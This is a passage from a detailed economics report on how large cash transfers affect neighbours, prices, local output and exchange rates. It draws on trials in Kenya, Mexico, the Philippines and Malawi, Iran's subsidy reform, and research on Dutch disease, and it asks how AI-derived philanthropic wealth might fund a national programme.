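| Consumption spending | +$339* | +$335* |
| Income, excluding transfers | +$136 | +$225* |
| Wages (part of income) | +$74 | +$183* |
| Value of assets, excluding land and house | +$183* | +$133 |
| Hours worked per week, whole household | +1.4 | −4.7 |

Families who had received $1,871 PPP and neighbours who had received no transfer were both spending about 13 percent more than households in areas that received little cash. Timing probably explains part of this surprising result, since recipients spent much of their money in the first months, before most of the interviews, while their neighbours' earnings grew later.

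The neighbours did not run down their savings or borrow more, and gifts from recipients came to only about $9 a year. Most of the neighbours' extra income came from wages. Their hourly pay rose by about $0.19, from $0.70, although this estimate is only borderline significant.

The gains went mainly to better-off neighbours. According to *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), by the US charity evaluator GiveWell, households without thatched roofs, who were too well off to qualify, gained $411 a year. Poor households in villages without transfers gained only $21, which could be due to chance. Better-off families are more likely to own a shop or have the skills employers want. Inequality did not fall significantly in villages that received transfers, even though the money went to poorer families, and wealth inequality rose slightly in villages without transfers.

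This split helps reconcile the result with GiveDirectly's first Kenyan trial, which surveyed only poor neighbours. These neighbours were consuming 4 percent less than similar families in other villages at the first survey and 16 percent less after three years. Flaws in that trial's comparison group may explain some of the gap, but both trials suggest that a poor family gains little when only its neighbours receive money.

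People who see a neighbour receive a year's income may also feel worse about their own lives. Egger and colleagues found no significant change in an index of non-recipients' psychological well-being. Their health, food security and safety from crime did not measurably worsen either, and children's education improved slightly. But most interviews took place many months after the money arrived, so the trial could have missed resentment that passed quickly.

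### Busier shops, not new ones

Business revenue per household rose by $322 a year (65 percent) in villages that received transfers and by $237 (48 percent) in villages that did not. Most of the increase came from retail and from manufacturing, which here mostly means grain mills and welding shops. Businesses spent more on wages, but their profits did not rise significantly, and profit per dollar of sales fell.

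The number of businesses did not change, and owners hardly invested in new equipment. Businesses owned by recipients grew no faster than others, though they should have grown faster if the transfers had worked mainly by giving owners capital. The growth seems to have come from customers having more money to spend. In the Kenyan basic income trial, by contrast, many new shops opened in villages that received lump sums.

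Average prices rose by 0.1 percent, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 0.22 percent with 95 percent confidence. Even in each market's month of heaviest payments, prices rose by about 0.4 percent. No product's price rose by more than 1.2 percent on average. Interest rates did not change. The price of land may have risen by 9 to 14 percent, but this estimate is uncertain.

### How spending and income each give 2.5

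The transfer multiplier is the rise in total local income for each dollar transferred into an area. If T is the total amount transferred and ΔGDP is the extra local output in each period, adjusted for inflation, then the multiplier M is:

M = (sum of ΔGDP over 29 months) / T

Economists can measure GDP by adding up what people spend on local output or what they earn from producing it. Egger and colleagues did both, using separate survey questions for each.

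| Spending | Per $1 transferred | Income | Per $1 transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and other everyday goods | $1.20 | Business profits | $1.68 |
| Housing and durable goods | $0.84 | Wages | $0.69 |
| Business investment | $0.48 | Income from capital | $0.06 |
| Business stocks | $0.07 | Business taxes | $0.04 |
| Total | $2.58 | Total | $2.47 |

Most of these businesses have one worker, the owner, so "profits" include what owners earn for their own time. Families that received no transfer made up 67 percent of the population but accounted for 82 percent of households' contribution to the spending total.

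Each total has a wide margin of error. Their average is 2.52, with a standard error of 1.39, which implies a 90 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 4.8. The researchers can be fairly confident that output rose, but less sure that it rose by more than a dollar for each dollar transferred. If the true multiplier were 1, the average would be this high about 14 percent of the time, and both estimates would be this high at once 7 percent of the time. The close agreement between the two estimates is reassuring about measurement, but because they come from the same villages, both could be too high by chance.

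Part of the uncertainty comes from the first nine months, when families were spending fastest and the researchers had the fewest interviews. Leaving those months out reduces the spending multiplier to 2.07 and the income multiplier to 1.44. Filling the gap with consumption data from the first Kenyan trial raises the spending multiplier to 3.14. Earlier, non-experimental estimates were somewhat lower on the whole, ranging from 1.5 to 2.6 for a Mexican transfer programme and from 1.6 to 1.9 in a simulation of transfers in rural Kenya.

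#### Following one dollar

A multiplier above 1 is possible because the same money changes hands several times. The researchers estimate that recipients spent 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months, and that at least four fifths of what people spent stayed in the area, paying for local goods and work. So about 76 cents of each dollar became someone else's income. If those people spent their money in the same way, the next round would add 58 cents (0.76 × 0.76), the one after that 44 cents, and so on. The total is:

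0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

This estimate is higher than the measured 2.5, partly because the formula assumes the money circulates forever, while the surveys covered 29 months. It is also very sensitive to the share spent locally. If 60 cents of each dollar were spent locally instead of 76, the multiplier would be 1.5. Places where families buy more from outside, or save more, should have much smaller multipliers.

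### Idle sellers and machines

Prices normally rise when a village suddenly spends much more, but they can stay flat if sellers have slack, meaning workers and machines that are idle part of the time. In *Slack and Economic Development*, Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured slack by surveying 5,380 businesses in Siaya and in four large markets in Nairobi, Kenya's capital. After some interviews, the interviewer stayed nearby for an hour and discreetly noted whether people in the business were working. Workers were busy less than half the time in villages, 62 percent of the time in rural markets and 85 percent in Nairobi. Machines in rural businesses ran for about 64 percent of the working day.

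The interviewers also asked owners what it would cost to produce 10 percent more. In rural markets, 40 percent said it would cost nothing extra, compared with 3 percent in Nairobi. The rural figures may understate slack, because interviewers visited on the weekly market day, when sellers are busiest.

Slack persists because some things come only in whole units. A village of 100 families needs a grain mill but may not bring enough maize to keep it busy. Nobody can buy half a mill, it is hard to hire a miller part-time, and people from farther away won't carry their maize for an hour. When families have more money and bring more grain, output rises first, because the miller can grind the extra grain at the usual price. Prices rise later, once the mill is running all day, until it becomes worth buying another mill.

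The researchers did not measure slack while GiveDirectly was making the payments, so they tested the explanation indirectly. In the Siaya trial, output grew most in the types of business with the most slack, such as carpentry. It also grew almost twice as much in businesses run by the owner alone as in those with employees.

### A model of larger transfers

Walker and colleagues built a model of Siaya's economy with 852 villages and towns and 71 markets, and simulated the payments in it. The simulated cash equalled 15 percent of GDP in the villages that received it, but about 5 percent for the whole county. The model produced inflation of 1.3 percent and a multiplier of 1.5, which is well below the trial's estimate of 2.5 but within its margin of error. The researchers could then change the size of the payments or the features of the economy in the model.

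| Simulation | Multiplier after inflation | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash worth 15% of paid villages' GDP | 1.54 | 1.3% |
| Same cash, workers can't leave farming | 1.58 | 4.5% |
| Same cash, businesses can hire any fraction of a worker | 1.14 | 3.3% |
| Same cash, much cheaper travel to the largest markets | 1.25 | 3.4% |
| Same cash, all paid in the largest towns | 1.42 | 2.2% |
| Cash worth 60% of GDP | Slightly below 1.54 | 6.2% |
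| Cash worth 60% of GDP, workers can't leave farming | 1.1 | 24% |

The last two rows matter most for a funder considering much larger transfers. Quadrupling the transfer reduces purchasing power only slightly if farm workers can quickly move into shops and workshops. If they can't, most of the extra output disappears and prices jump. Farm employment fell by about 8 percent in the trial, so some workers did move, but the trial doesn't show whether enough would move after a payment four times as large.

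The trial compares places with more cash nearby to places with less, so it can't detect an effect that reaches the whole county. When the researchers applied the trial's method to data simulated with the model, it missed about a fifth of the rise in income and more than a third of the rise in prices. In the simulation, higher wages and profits outweighed higher prices in all but six of the villages that received no cash, and those six each lost less than 1 percent of their purchasing power. GiveWell suspects instead that price rises hurt distant villages more than extra income helped them, which would make the trial's estimate of the neighbours' gain too high. The simulation is evidence against this, but its result depends on the model being right about how people shop and move between jobs.

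### What the extra output cost

With a multiplier of 2.5, a $1 transfer raises local output by $2.50, but the benefit to the village is the value of that output minus what the extra labour, machine time and materials used to produce it would otherwise have been worth. A woman who already minds her stall all day gives up very little by serving ten customers instead of five. If she had to leave her farm to serve them, the lost harvest would have to be subtracted.

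In Siaya, most of the extra output seems to have come from idle resources. Households' total working hours did not change significantly. People did about two more hours of paid work a week, but Egger and colleagues calculate that this could explain only about a 5 percent rise in output, far less than they measured. They conclude that the extra income was worth close to its face value to the people who earned it. This may be a slight overestimate, since busy days are more tiring than quiet ones and some owners look after children while they wait for customers. In the model of Siaya's economy, about half of a fully busy worker's pay is compensation for effort.

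Some of the money also left the area. Retailers may spend up to 57 percent of their revenue on goods they resell, many from other parts of Kenya or abroad. The researchers estimate that these imports made up at most a fifth of local spending. Subtracting a fifth reduces the spending multiplier from 2.58 to about 2.05. The money spent on imports still created income for people who made and transported the goods outside Siaya.

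Over all the rounds of spending, about 70 cents of each dollar transferred ends up paying for goods from outside, and people save about 30 cents. The extra output comes from the local spending before that. Without further payments the extra demand should eventually fade, unless people have used the money to build something that keeps earning. In the surveys five to seven years later, neighbours were consuming 8 percent more than distant households, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the extra demand lasted.

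It also matters that the money came from foreign donors. If the Kenyan government had taxed people in Nairobi to fund the payments, those people would have spent less, and some shops there would have lost customers. A foreign gift of AI wealth would avoid that loss, although a gift large enough to cover a country could affect its exchange rate.

### Remote villages in Mexico and the Philippines

Prices have risen more in some other places. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran studied a Mexican government programme that gave poor households either food or cash worth about $20 a month. According to GiveWell, cash did not detectably raise prices on average, but food prices rose in the most remote and poorest villages that received it. Food deliveries lowered local prices because they increased the supply of food, while cash increased only the demand.

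Sellers in those Mexican villages may have had more power to raise prices than sellers in Siaya, where the typical market had 82 businesses. A typical Mexican village had four shops and the next village was hours away, so a shopkeeper who charged more would keep most customers.

In the Philippines, Deon Filmer, Jed Friedman, Eeshani Kandpal and Junko Onishi studied a government programme that paid poor families $11 to $32 a month. Average prices hardly changed there either. But in the remote villages where the largest share of families qualified, perishable foods such as eggs and fish became 6 to 8 percent more expensive. Families that did not qualify paid the higher prices with no extra income. Among their children, stunting (being very short for one's age) rose by 11 percentage points.

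This is the clearest case of a cash programme harming neighbours. Even a 6 to 8 percent rise in the price of eggs can matter for stunting when children are already eating close to the minimum they need. Because the payments came every month, they would have pushed up food prices for longer than a single payment.

Researchers found no such harm in other GiveDirectly trials. In Liberia and Malawi, the charity tested three payment sizes, and Innovations for Poverty Action tracked food prices in 95 Liberian and 80 Malawian markets. Aggarwal, Aker and colleagues (2022) found no evidence of effects on prices or on households without transfers. Researchers also found no statistically significant effects on neighbours' consumption in the Kenyan basic income trial and one of the Rwandan trials, but neither study was large enough to rule out moderate effects.

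### When prices are likely to rise

Remoteness affects prices in two opposing ways. A remote market usually has more idle sellers, who can serve new customers at the old price. But it also has fewer competing shops and costlier deliveries, which make price rises more likely. In the Siaya trial, Egger and colleagues found slightly larger price rises in isolated markets, while Walker and colleagues, using more prices from the same trial, found them concentrated in the busiest markets. The average effect was so close to zero that the Kenyan data can't reliably show which markets are most at risk. The Mexican and Philippine results are more worrying because the price rises in remote villages were large enough to detect.

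The share of households that receive money determines both how much demand grows and who suffers if prices rise. If a programme pays nearly everyone, prices may rise, but almost everyone has extra money to cover the increase. Neighbours probably fare worst when enough families receive cash to raise prices and a minority receives nothing. The remote Philippine villages fit this description. GiveDirectly now usually pays every household in a chosen village, which largely avoids the problem within villages but not between them.

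Prices are more likely to rise for perishable food than for rice, soap or roofing sheets. A trader can order another lorry of roofing sheets, but local hens can't quickly lay more eggs, and fish spoils on a long journey without ice. Livestock prices could rise for a similar reason if many families buy a cow in the same month, although they did not rise in Siaya.

The season probably matters too. Food stocks are lowest just before a harvest, and farm workers are busiest at planting and harvest time, so less spare food and labour would be available to meet extra spending in those months. The Siaya estimate averages over more than two years of payments, so it can't show how prices respond in the worst month. However, a credit programme elsewhere in Kenya shifted local grain prices by changing the supply of staple foods, suggesting that the timing of sales and purchases can matter.

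### Discounting the multiplier elsewhere

In a review of the evidence, GiveWell (2018) included a small penalty for harm to neighbours because three studies had found such harm. After the Siaya results, GiveWell replaced the penalty with a benefit, but made it much smaller than the trial implies. The table shows its calculation for Kenya.

| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier measured in Siaya | | 2.50 |
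| Remove recipients' own gains, which it counts separately | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| Allow for doubts about the estimate | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Allow for different places and for paying whole villages | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Allow for gains going to better-off families | 0.80 | 0.67 |

For every dollar of benefit to recipients in Kenya, GiveWell counts about 67 cents of benefit to their neighbours. It would count $1.75 if it accepted the trial's result in full. For Malawi and Mozambique, which are poorer and more rural, it counts about 59 cents.

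GiveWell's largest discount reflects doubts about the estimate itself. The margin of error is wide, the researchers could not observe imports directly, and most other GiveDirectly trials had found no effect on neighbours or a slightly negative one. GiveWell also found it surprising that even eggs, which are hard to transport, had not risen in price. However, an independent reanalysis of the Siaya data, which GiveWell paid for, found no major problems, and GiveWell considers the trial better designed to detect these effects than the earlier ones.

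Economists GiveWell consulted disagreed about the size of the discounts. Dennis Egger, who helped run the Siaya trial, thought them reasonable but somewhat cautious. Berk Özler, who worked on the Malawian trial of payments to girls, thought some of them too small, because poor neighbours had gained so little. Craig McIntosh, who ran the Rwandan trials, agreed with Özler that the effects on neighbours matter much less than those on recipients. GiveWell calls the adjustments speculative, and the evidence supports little more than the conclusion that effects on neighbours are positive on average and probably smaller than in Siaya.

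### Paying everyone in a Malawian district

There is almost no direct evidence for the discount for different places, because the transfers in Siaya were small compared with those some funders now plan. GiveDirectly has since paid about $550 to every adult in Khongoni, a rural area of Malawi near the capital, Lilongwe. The programme reached more than 85,000 people, and the charity estimates that the inflow was about equal to the local economy's annual output. According to GiveDirectly's *Can cash accelerate the end of extreme poverty* (2025), prices in Khongoni rose by only about 1 percent compared with surrounding areas, and the difference was gone after five months.

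The charity gives several reasons. Families spread their spending over months and could shop in Lilongwe if local sellers charged too much. Traders ordered more stock, and new traders arrived. Some sellers said they kept prices steady because they would need customers' goodwill once the cash was gone.

If prices stay low because traders bring in goods from the city, rather than because of local slack, recipients still get full value for their money, but much of it leaves the area in the first round of spending. Low inflation in Khongoni therefore helped recipients but doesn't show that the local multiplier was high. The surrounding areas may also have sold goods to Khongoni, which could have raised their own prices and made Khongoni's increase look smaller by comparison.

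The charity also reports that the share of adults living above $3.00 a day rose from 36 percent to about 79 percent a year after the payment. This is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial because it compares the same area before and after, so a better harvest could account for some of the change. About 14 points of the rise come from counting the estimated value of using durable goods such as roofs and mattresses. The charity first put the starting share at 18 percent, then revised it to 36 percent after changing its methods, including how it converted the currency.

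A randomized trial in Chiradzulu, a district in southern Malawi, will test payments on this scale. *The General Equilibrium Effects of Large Universal Cash Transfers in Malawi* (Egger, Mughogho and Walker, 2025) describes a plan that covers about 900 villages and 400,000 people. The transfers will equal 70 to 100 percent of GDP in the villages that receive them and about 40 percent across the district, compared with 5 percent across Siaya county in the Kenyan trial. The researchers have randomized the payments at three levels, from single villages up to groups of many villages, to detect effects over longer distances than in the Kenyan trial.

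GiveWell is paying for part of the data collection. It writes in *University of Oxford — Support for GiveDirectly General Equilibrium RCT in Malawi* (2025) that it was unsure how the Kenyan results would apply in poorer, less connected areas where most people receive money. The researchers will track more than 100 prices every month and survey households every quarter. In their proposal, *High-Frequency Engel and Supply Curves in General Equilibrium* (2024), Egger, Graff and colleagues also plan to measure whether new traders arrive, imports grow and idle capacity falls, which should help to separate the role of idle capacity from that of imports.

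The trial will also test whether inflation can be limited cheaply by telling some local businesses in advance that the cash is coming, so that they can order stock before demand rises. GiveDirectly is separately piloting payments of $550, $750 and $1,000 to see whether larger sums have greater effects. It aims to have paid 185,000 people in the district by early 2027.

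## National programmes and the risks of very large inflows

Nobody has randomized cash payments across an entire low-income country. Randomizing among districts could not show how the payments affect the exchange rate, because every district uses the same currency. Economists instead study national cash programmes and earlier surges of foreign aid. Iran is the most useful case because it paid cash to almost its whole population, although it is richer than the countries in the trials.

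### Iran's monthly payments

On 19 December 2010 the Iranian government doubled the price of bread and raised energy prices up to ninefold. The same day, it let households withdraw cash it had already deposited in their bank accounts. The payment was 455,000 rials a month for each person, including children, worth $45 at the time, or about $90 PPP. Coverage rose from 82 percent of the population in the first four months to about 95 percent, according to *Iran's subsidy reform from promise to disappointment* (Salehi-Isfahani, 2014).

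Iran had planned to pay only poorer households. *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019) describes how the government sorted families into three income groups, then dropped the plan after a wave of protests. Years later, officials removed about 5 million people from the rolls and had to restore 1.5 million of them after complaints.

Iran's cash payment equalled about 80 percent of household spending for the poorest tenth of rural Iranians and 42 percent for the poorest tenth in cities, compared with 5 to 10 percent for the richest. Karshenas and Tabatabai cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the payments totalled 6.1 percent of GDP in the first year.

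The payment was this large because of a loophole. Parliament had capped the first year's revenue from higher prices at a level that would have supported about $17 a month per person. The government waited nine months, then raised prices steeply enough to collect much of the year's allowance in the last three months and pay it out over those months. It kept paying $45 after that, although payments exceeded the extra revenue by about a third. A fund that based a monthly payment on the value of its AI shares in a good year would make the same mistake.

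### Poverty, diets and work

Poverty in Iran fell while the economy stagnated. Using a line of $5 PPP a day, Salehi-Isfahani found that the poverty rate halved, from 10.2 percent in 2009 to 5.1 percent in 2012. Spending per person rose by 30 percent near the bottom of the distribution and did not change in the middle. Iran's programme had no comparison group, but it is hard to see what besides the transfers could have helped the poor so much in those years.

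Diets seem to have improved too. *Cash Transfers, Food Consumption, and Nutrition of the Poor in Iran*, a preliminary paper by Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour (2020), reports that red meat consumption among the poorest tenth rose from 90 to 229 grams a month per person. Part of that increase would have happened without the transfers, because the paper ranks households by their spending in 2010, and some of the poorest were just having a bad year. Its better evidence comes from comparing families paid on time with families paid late, which also points to more food and more protein.

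The same delay allowed a test of whether people worked less. About 30 percent of households missed the registration deadline and got their first payment three months after everyone else. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018), in *Cash transfers and labor supply*, found no drop in hours or employment among those paid first. They also compared households where the payment was a large share of income with those where it was a small share, and found that women and self-employed men worked more. The IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* (2018), a summary by the same economists, suggests that the cash paid for childcare, transport and business costs.

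Three months is a short period to test, and families who knew the money was coming had little reason to behave differently while they waited. Karshenas and Tabatabai also note that the share of Iranian women in the labour force fell from 12.1 to 10.0 percent between 2009 and 2011, perhaps because the cash went to household heads, about 90 percent of whom are men. A national fall could have many causes, but comparing early and late recipients could not detect a fall that affected both groups.

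### Why prices rose

Inflation reached an annual rate of 40 percent in the three months after the reform. It surged twice more, when sanctions cut Iran's oil exports and when the rial collapsed in September 2012. Salehi-Isfahani attributes the first surge to energy prices and the later ones to sanctions and the currency. Between surges, inflation returned to the 15 to 20 percent that had been normal in Iran for two decades.

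The cash programme still contributed, because the government printed money to cover the programme's deficit, which was 1 to 2 percent of GDP a year. A state housing programme, also financed with new money, cost nearly twice as much as the cash programme's deficits over three years.

Karshenas and Tabatabai doubt that the cash added much to inflation. State utilities kept part of the revenue from higher prices, so the programme took less from public finances than its accounts suggest, and households tend to save more of their income than the government does. Inflation also fell in the second half of the first year while the payments continued, which supports their view. But new money can take more than a year to raise prices, and by then sanctions had made it impossible to separate the causes of inflation.

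Inflation eroded the payments far more than the payments raised prices. The government left the amount at 455,000 rials, which had lost 70 percent of its purchasing power by 2017. *The Wrecking Force of Inflation* (Enami and Lustig, 2018) estimates that the payment's effect on poverty shrank by about 40 percent in five years, leaving roughly five more people in every hundred poor. By 2021 the payment was worth about $1.50 a month, according to *Social protection in Iran*. In January 2026, during street protests, the government announced a monthly grocery credit of 10 million rials per person. That is 22 times the original amount in rials, but it was worth about $7, according to Reuters' *Iran promises reforms as it seeks to quell street protests* (2026).

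A foreign donor could avoid much of this loss by fixing the payment in dollars and converting it each month, since each dollar would buy more rials as the currency fell. This works only if the donor can convert at a realistic exchange rate.

### Brazil and Mongolia

Bolsa Família, Brazil's national programme for poor families, provides stronger evidence on jobs because it expanded more in some municipalities than in others. François Gerard, Joana Naritomi and Joana Silva studied a 2009 expansion and found that formal employment rose more where the programme grew more, which they attribute to recipients' extra spending. As in Siaya, a comparison between places can't detect nationwide effects. Brazil funds the programme from its own budget in its own currency, so it provides little evidence on the effects of foreign money.

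Mongolia's experience is closer to a windfall from AI. Between 2010 and 2012, the government paid citizens monthly sums from mining revenue, partly using advance payments from mining companies. It then dropped the universal payment because mining income could not sustain it.

### How dollars become local money

Suppose a charity brings $1 million to Malawi to pay people in kwacha, the national currency. It sells the dollars to a commercial bank at the official rate, which was about K1,750 per dollar at the end of March 2026, according to CDH Investment Bank's *Economic Review First Quarter 2026* (2026). The charity then sends K1.75 billion to people's phones, and the bank now holds the dollars.

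The effect on prices depends mostly on who buys those dollars next. If the bank sells them to a trader who imports cooking oil, the trader pays K1.75 billion and brings in $1 million of oil. Shops then have more to sell as recipients have more to spend, so there is little pressure on prices.

If the central bank buys the dollars and keeps them, it pays with newly created kwacha. The country's foreign reserves grow by $1 million, but no extra oil arrives. Recipients then compete with everyone else for the same goods, and prices rise unless local producers have enough slack to meet the demand. The central bank can take the new money out of circulation by selling bonds, but it may have to offer higher interest to find buyers, which makes loans more expensive for businesses.

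The currency appreciates when donors sell more dollars than importers want at the current rate. Banks then offer fewer kwacha for each dollar, imports get cheaper, and importers buy more until they have used up the extra dollars. If the government holds the rate fixed, local wages and prices can rise instead. Either way, local goods become more expensive relative to foreign ones, which economists call a real appreciation.

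Very large inflows hurt exporters by strengthening the currency or raising local costs. Suppose a Malawian tea company sells a shipment for $1,000, or K1.75 million, and spends K1.6 million on wages and other local costs. If the kwacha strengthens by a tenth, the company receives K1.575 million and loses money. If the exchange rate stays fixed but local costs rise by a tenth, it spends K1.76 million and also loses money. Economists call this effect Dutch disease, because Dutch manufacturers struggled after the discovery of natural gas in the Netherlands.

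### Spending aid and absorbing it

The IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Managing Increased Aid Inflows* (2005) separates two decisions about extra aid. The government decides how much to spend, and the central bank largely decides how much the country absorbs by selling the aid dollars or keeping them (Aiyar, Berg and Hussain, *The Macroeconomic Management of Increased Aid*, 2008). Absorption is how far the extra aid widens the gap between what the country buys from abroad and what it earns there.

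| | Central bank sells the dollars | Central bank keeps the dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Money is spent locally | More imports; the currency may strengthen | More money for the same goods; higher prices or interest rates |
| Money is not spent | Less local money in circulation, so lower inflation | Larger reserves and little other effect |

When aid goes directly to households as cash, the government can't choose to leave it unspent, and only what families save stays out of the economy. A government worried about inflation can delay building a road, but it can't delay a payment that has already reached someone's phone. The central bank's decision therefore matters even more than it does with ordinary aid.

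*The Macroeconomic Management of Increased Aid* examined surges of aid to Ethiopia, Ghana, Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda and found no sign that they had pushed up real exchange rates. This does not show that large inflows are harmless. A later IMF review found that countries absorbed much less aid than projected. If central banks kept many of the dollars, there was little upward pressure on the currencies, but people also got fewer imports than the aid could have bought.

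### Aid and export industries

*Aid, Dutch Disease, and Manufacturing Growth* (Rajan and Subramanian, 2009) provides the best-known evidence of harm. Countries that receive more aid differ from others in many ways, so Rajan and Subramanian compared industries within each country. They classed an industry as exportable if it typically sold a large share of its output abroad. If aid strengthens currencies, exportable industries should lag furthest behind the others in the countries that receive the most aid.

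In 32 countries in the 1980s, each extra 1 percent of GDP in aid was associated with exportable industries growing about 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than other industries. For clothing, footwear and similar industries, the difference was about 1 point. These differences are large, since the typical industry in the sample grew by less than 2 percent a year. Results for 15 countries in the 1990s were similar.

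Donors might favour countries whose currencies were already overvalued, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Rajan and Subramanian used only the part of aid predicted by donors' ties to recipients, such as colonial history and a shared language, and the effect remained. They also found that most of the effect disappeared once they accounted for how overvalued each currency was, as expected if aid acts through the exchange rate.

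David Roodman replied in the Center for Global Development's *Does Aid Cause Dutch Disease?* (2009). He trusted the method more than he trusted most research on aid, but noted that it measures only a difference between industries. Aid could have raised growth in all of them, but by less in the exporting ones. The method also assumes that the conditions that attract aid to a country, such as recovery from a civil war, affect all its industries equally. Subramanian, in *Arvind Subramanian replies to his (and our) critics*, answered that a longer version of the original paper had found slower growth in manufacturing as a whole, though he called this result weaker. He added that poor countries have mostly grown rich through exports, so even a relative decline in exporting industries hurts them. Owen Barder, in *Aid, income and dutch disease*, thinks it highly unlikely that Dutch disease makes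 aid harmful overall.

Roodman is right about what the study can show, and Subramanian's last point depends on a separate debate about exports and growth. But a cash programme may not act like the aid in the study. Aid often pays for clinics, schools and construction, which compete with exporters for scarce skilled workers. Rajan and Subramanian say that aid should harm exporters less when it pays for imports or for labour that is not scarce. Cash recipients buy food and roofing and hire carpenters who have time to spare, so cash may do less harm to exporters per dollar.

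In an earlier paper, *What Undermines Aid's Impact on Growth?*, the same two economists found no such harm from remittances, the money migrants send home, which also goes directly to families. But migrants can send less when a dollar buys less in their home country, while a donor with a fixed budget would probably keep sending the same amount.

### A billion dollars a year in Malawi

Malawi has 24.75 million people, according to the IMF, so $1 billion would come to about $40 each. Its official foreign reserves were $118 million in 2025, which the IMF (2025) says was enough for 0.3 months of imports. That implies imports of roughly $4.5 billion a year. The World Bank (2026) puts imports at more than two and a half times exports, and the current account deficit, the gap between what a country pays abroad and what it earns there, at nearly 20 percent of GDP. If trade accounts for most of that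 gap, GDP is about $13.5 billion.

| Measure | Malawi | $1 billion in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at the official exchange rate | About $13.5 billion | About 7% |
| GDP at the parallel-market rate | About $5.6 billion | About 18% |
| Imports in a year | About $4.5 billion | About 22% |
| Exports in a year | Up to $1.8 billion | More than half |
| Official foreign reserves | $118 million | More than 8 times |
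| Last IMF loan programme | $175 million | Nearly 6 times |

Malawi received only $35 million of that IMF loan before the programme lapsed in 2025, according to Polity's *IMF says Malawi credit programme hinges on economic reforms* (2026).

The table has two figures for GDP because Malawi has two exchange rates. The government has held the official rate nearly fixed since 2024, and dollars are scarce at that price. On the parallel market, outside the official system, a dollar cost about K4,200 in early 2026, over 140 percent more than at the official rate.

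A charity that converts money through the banks would therefore give each person about K70,000 a year, although the same $40 would fetch K170,000 on the parallel market. Whoever buys the charity's dollars at the official rate keeps the difference. Recipients lose less than the full 58 percent in purchasing power, because some goods, such as those imported with official dollars, sell for less than the parallel rate would imply. Even so, a large part of the gift could go to well-connected importers or the government. Before sending a billion dollars, a donor could reasonably insist that they be exchanged at a market rate.

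The central bank would be under heavy pressure to keep the dollars. If it kept a full year's payments, reserves would rise from about a third of a month of imports to about three months. But it would have to create K1.75 trillion to buy the dollars, and inflation was already 23.8 percent in March, which the IMF blames partly on money growth. If the dollars went to importers instead, Malawi could import about a fifth more fuel, fertiliser, medicine and other goods, and recipients' money would be more likely to keep its value.

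Exporters would face more competition for workers and perhaps a stronger currency. By Rajan and Subramanian's estimate, an inflow of 7 percent of GDP would slow the growth of exportable industries by about 3.5 percentage points a year relative to other industries, leaving them roughly a sixth smaller after five years than they would otherwise have been. This is a rough guess, because the average country in their 1980s sample received aid worth 5.3 percent of GDP, and adding 7 percent would more than double that. Their data also cover manufacturing, while Malawi mostly exports crops such as tobacco. With donors cutting aid, some of the new money would replace dollars that Malawi has already lost.

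The kwacha is already overvalued, which the World Bank says discourages exports. A billion dollars a year could ease the shortage of foreign currency, or it could let the government put off a devaluation for another five years. If the government delayed, exporters would stay weak until the payments stopped, and Malawi would then have to cut its imports by about a fifth or quickly find new exports.

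### Why the Kenyan villages may mislead

As a share of GDP, the Malawian inflow looks no larger than the one in Siaya. That inflow was 16 percent of GDP in the paid villages and 5 percent across the county, and it barely moved prices. But the whole Kenyan trial paid out only about $10.5 million, far too little to affect the Kenyan shilling.

Siaya could also buy from the rest of Kenya. A shopkeeper who ran out of soap could order more from Nairobi and pay in shillings, but a country needs foreign currency to restock from abroad. The donor would supply dollars, but traders could import more soap only if the central bank and the commercial banks passed those dollars on to them.

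Comparing villages would also have missed any rise in the shilling, since they all use it. GiveDirectly's Chiradzulu trial in Malawi will have the same problem with the kwacha, and it involves much more money. Paying 185,000 people $550 each would bring in about $100 million, nearly as much as the country's official reserves in 2025. Researchers could at least track what happens to those dollars.

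The Kenyan payments ended within about two years, too soon for an exporter to close a factory because of them. Over five years, exporters have time to leave, which would make a national programme more harmful than the Kenyan results suggest. Farm workers also have time to move into the trades that recipients spend money on, which would make the programme less inflationary.

### A proposed national trial

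In August 2026 a Brookings working group proposed a national cash transfer programme in one unnamed country, funded at about $1 billion a year, preferably for five years. A few wealthy donors would provide the money, and a willing government would run the programme with them and possibly add funds of its own. Homi Kharas and Michael Faye, GiveDirectly's chief executive, led the group, and GiveDirectly would be an obvious candidate to deliver the payments.

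The programme would test whether lump sums or regular payments work better at national scale, how to choose recipients without causing a political backlash, and what a sustained inflow does to the exchange rate. The donors and the government would agree in advance on what counts as success, and independent experts would review the results.

Kharas and colleagues call this a no-lose proposal, but people outside the programme could lose. A tobacco worker whose employer closes because of a stronger currency is worse off, and so is a family that gets no cash and pays more for food. The no-lose claim also seems inconsistent with Kharas and colleagues' own list of serious concerns, which includes exchange rates. They argue that if only a tenth of recipients escaped extreme poverty for good, that would still be 500,000 to 1 million people. This implies 5 to 10 million recipients, or $500 to $1,000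 each over the five years before delivery costs.

The trial would also measure local effects more reliably than effects on the exchange rate. The government could introduce payments district by district in random order, and researchers could then compare early and late districts to measure effects on consumption, businesses and local prices. The whole country shares one exchange rate, so researchers would have no similar comparison for it. If a drought or a fall in tobacco prices came in the second year, economists would struggle to separate its effect on the exchange rate from that of the payments, just as they still struggle to separate the effects of Iran's payments from those of sanctions. Donors could make the effect of the payments clearer by publishing the payment schedule in advance, building up to the full amount over a year or two, and requiring monthly figures on who bought the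 dollars and at what price.

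## How much AI money could reach poor countries

The national trial that the Brookings group proposed would need about $1 billion a year. Shareholders in two AI companies have pledged more than 500 times that amount to charity, and the money could start to arrive in 2027. However, almost all of it is in unsold shares, and no one has said how much will go to poor countries. Other proposed sources, such as a tax on AI profits or a worldwide dividend, depend on contracts, laws or treaties that nobody has signed.

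### The OpenAI Foundation

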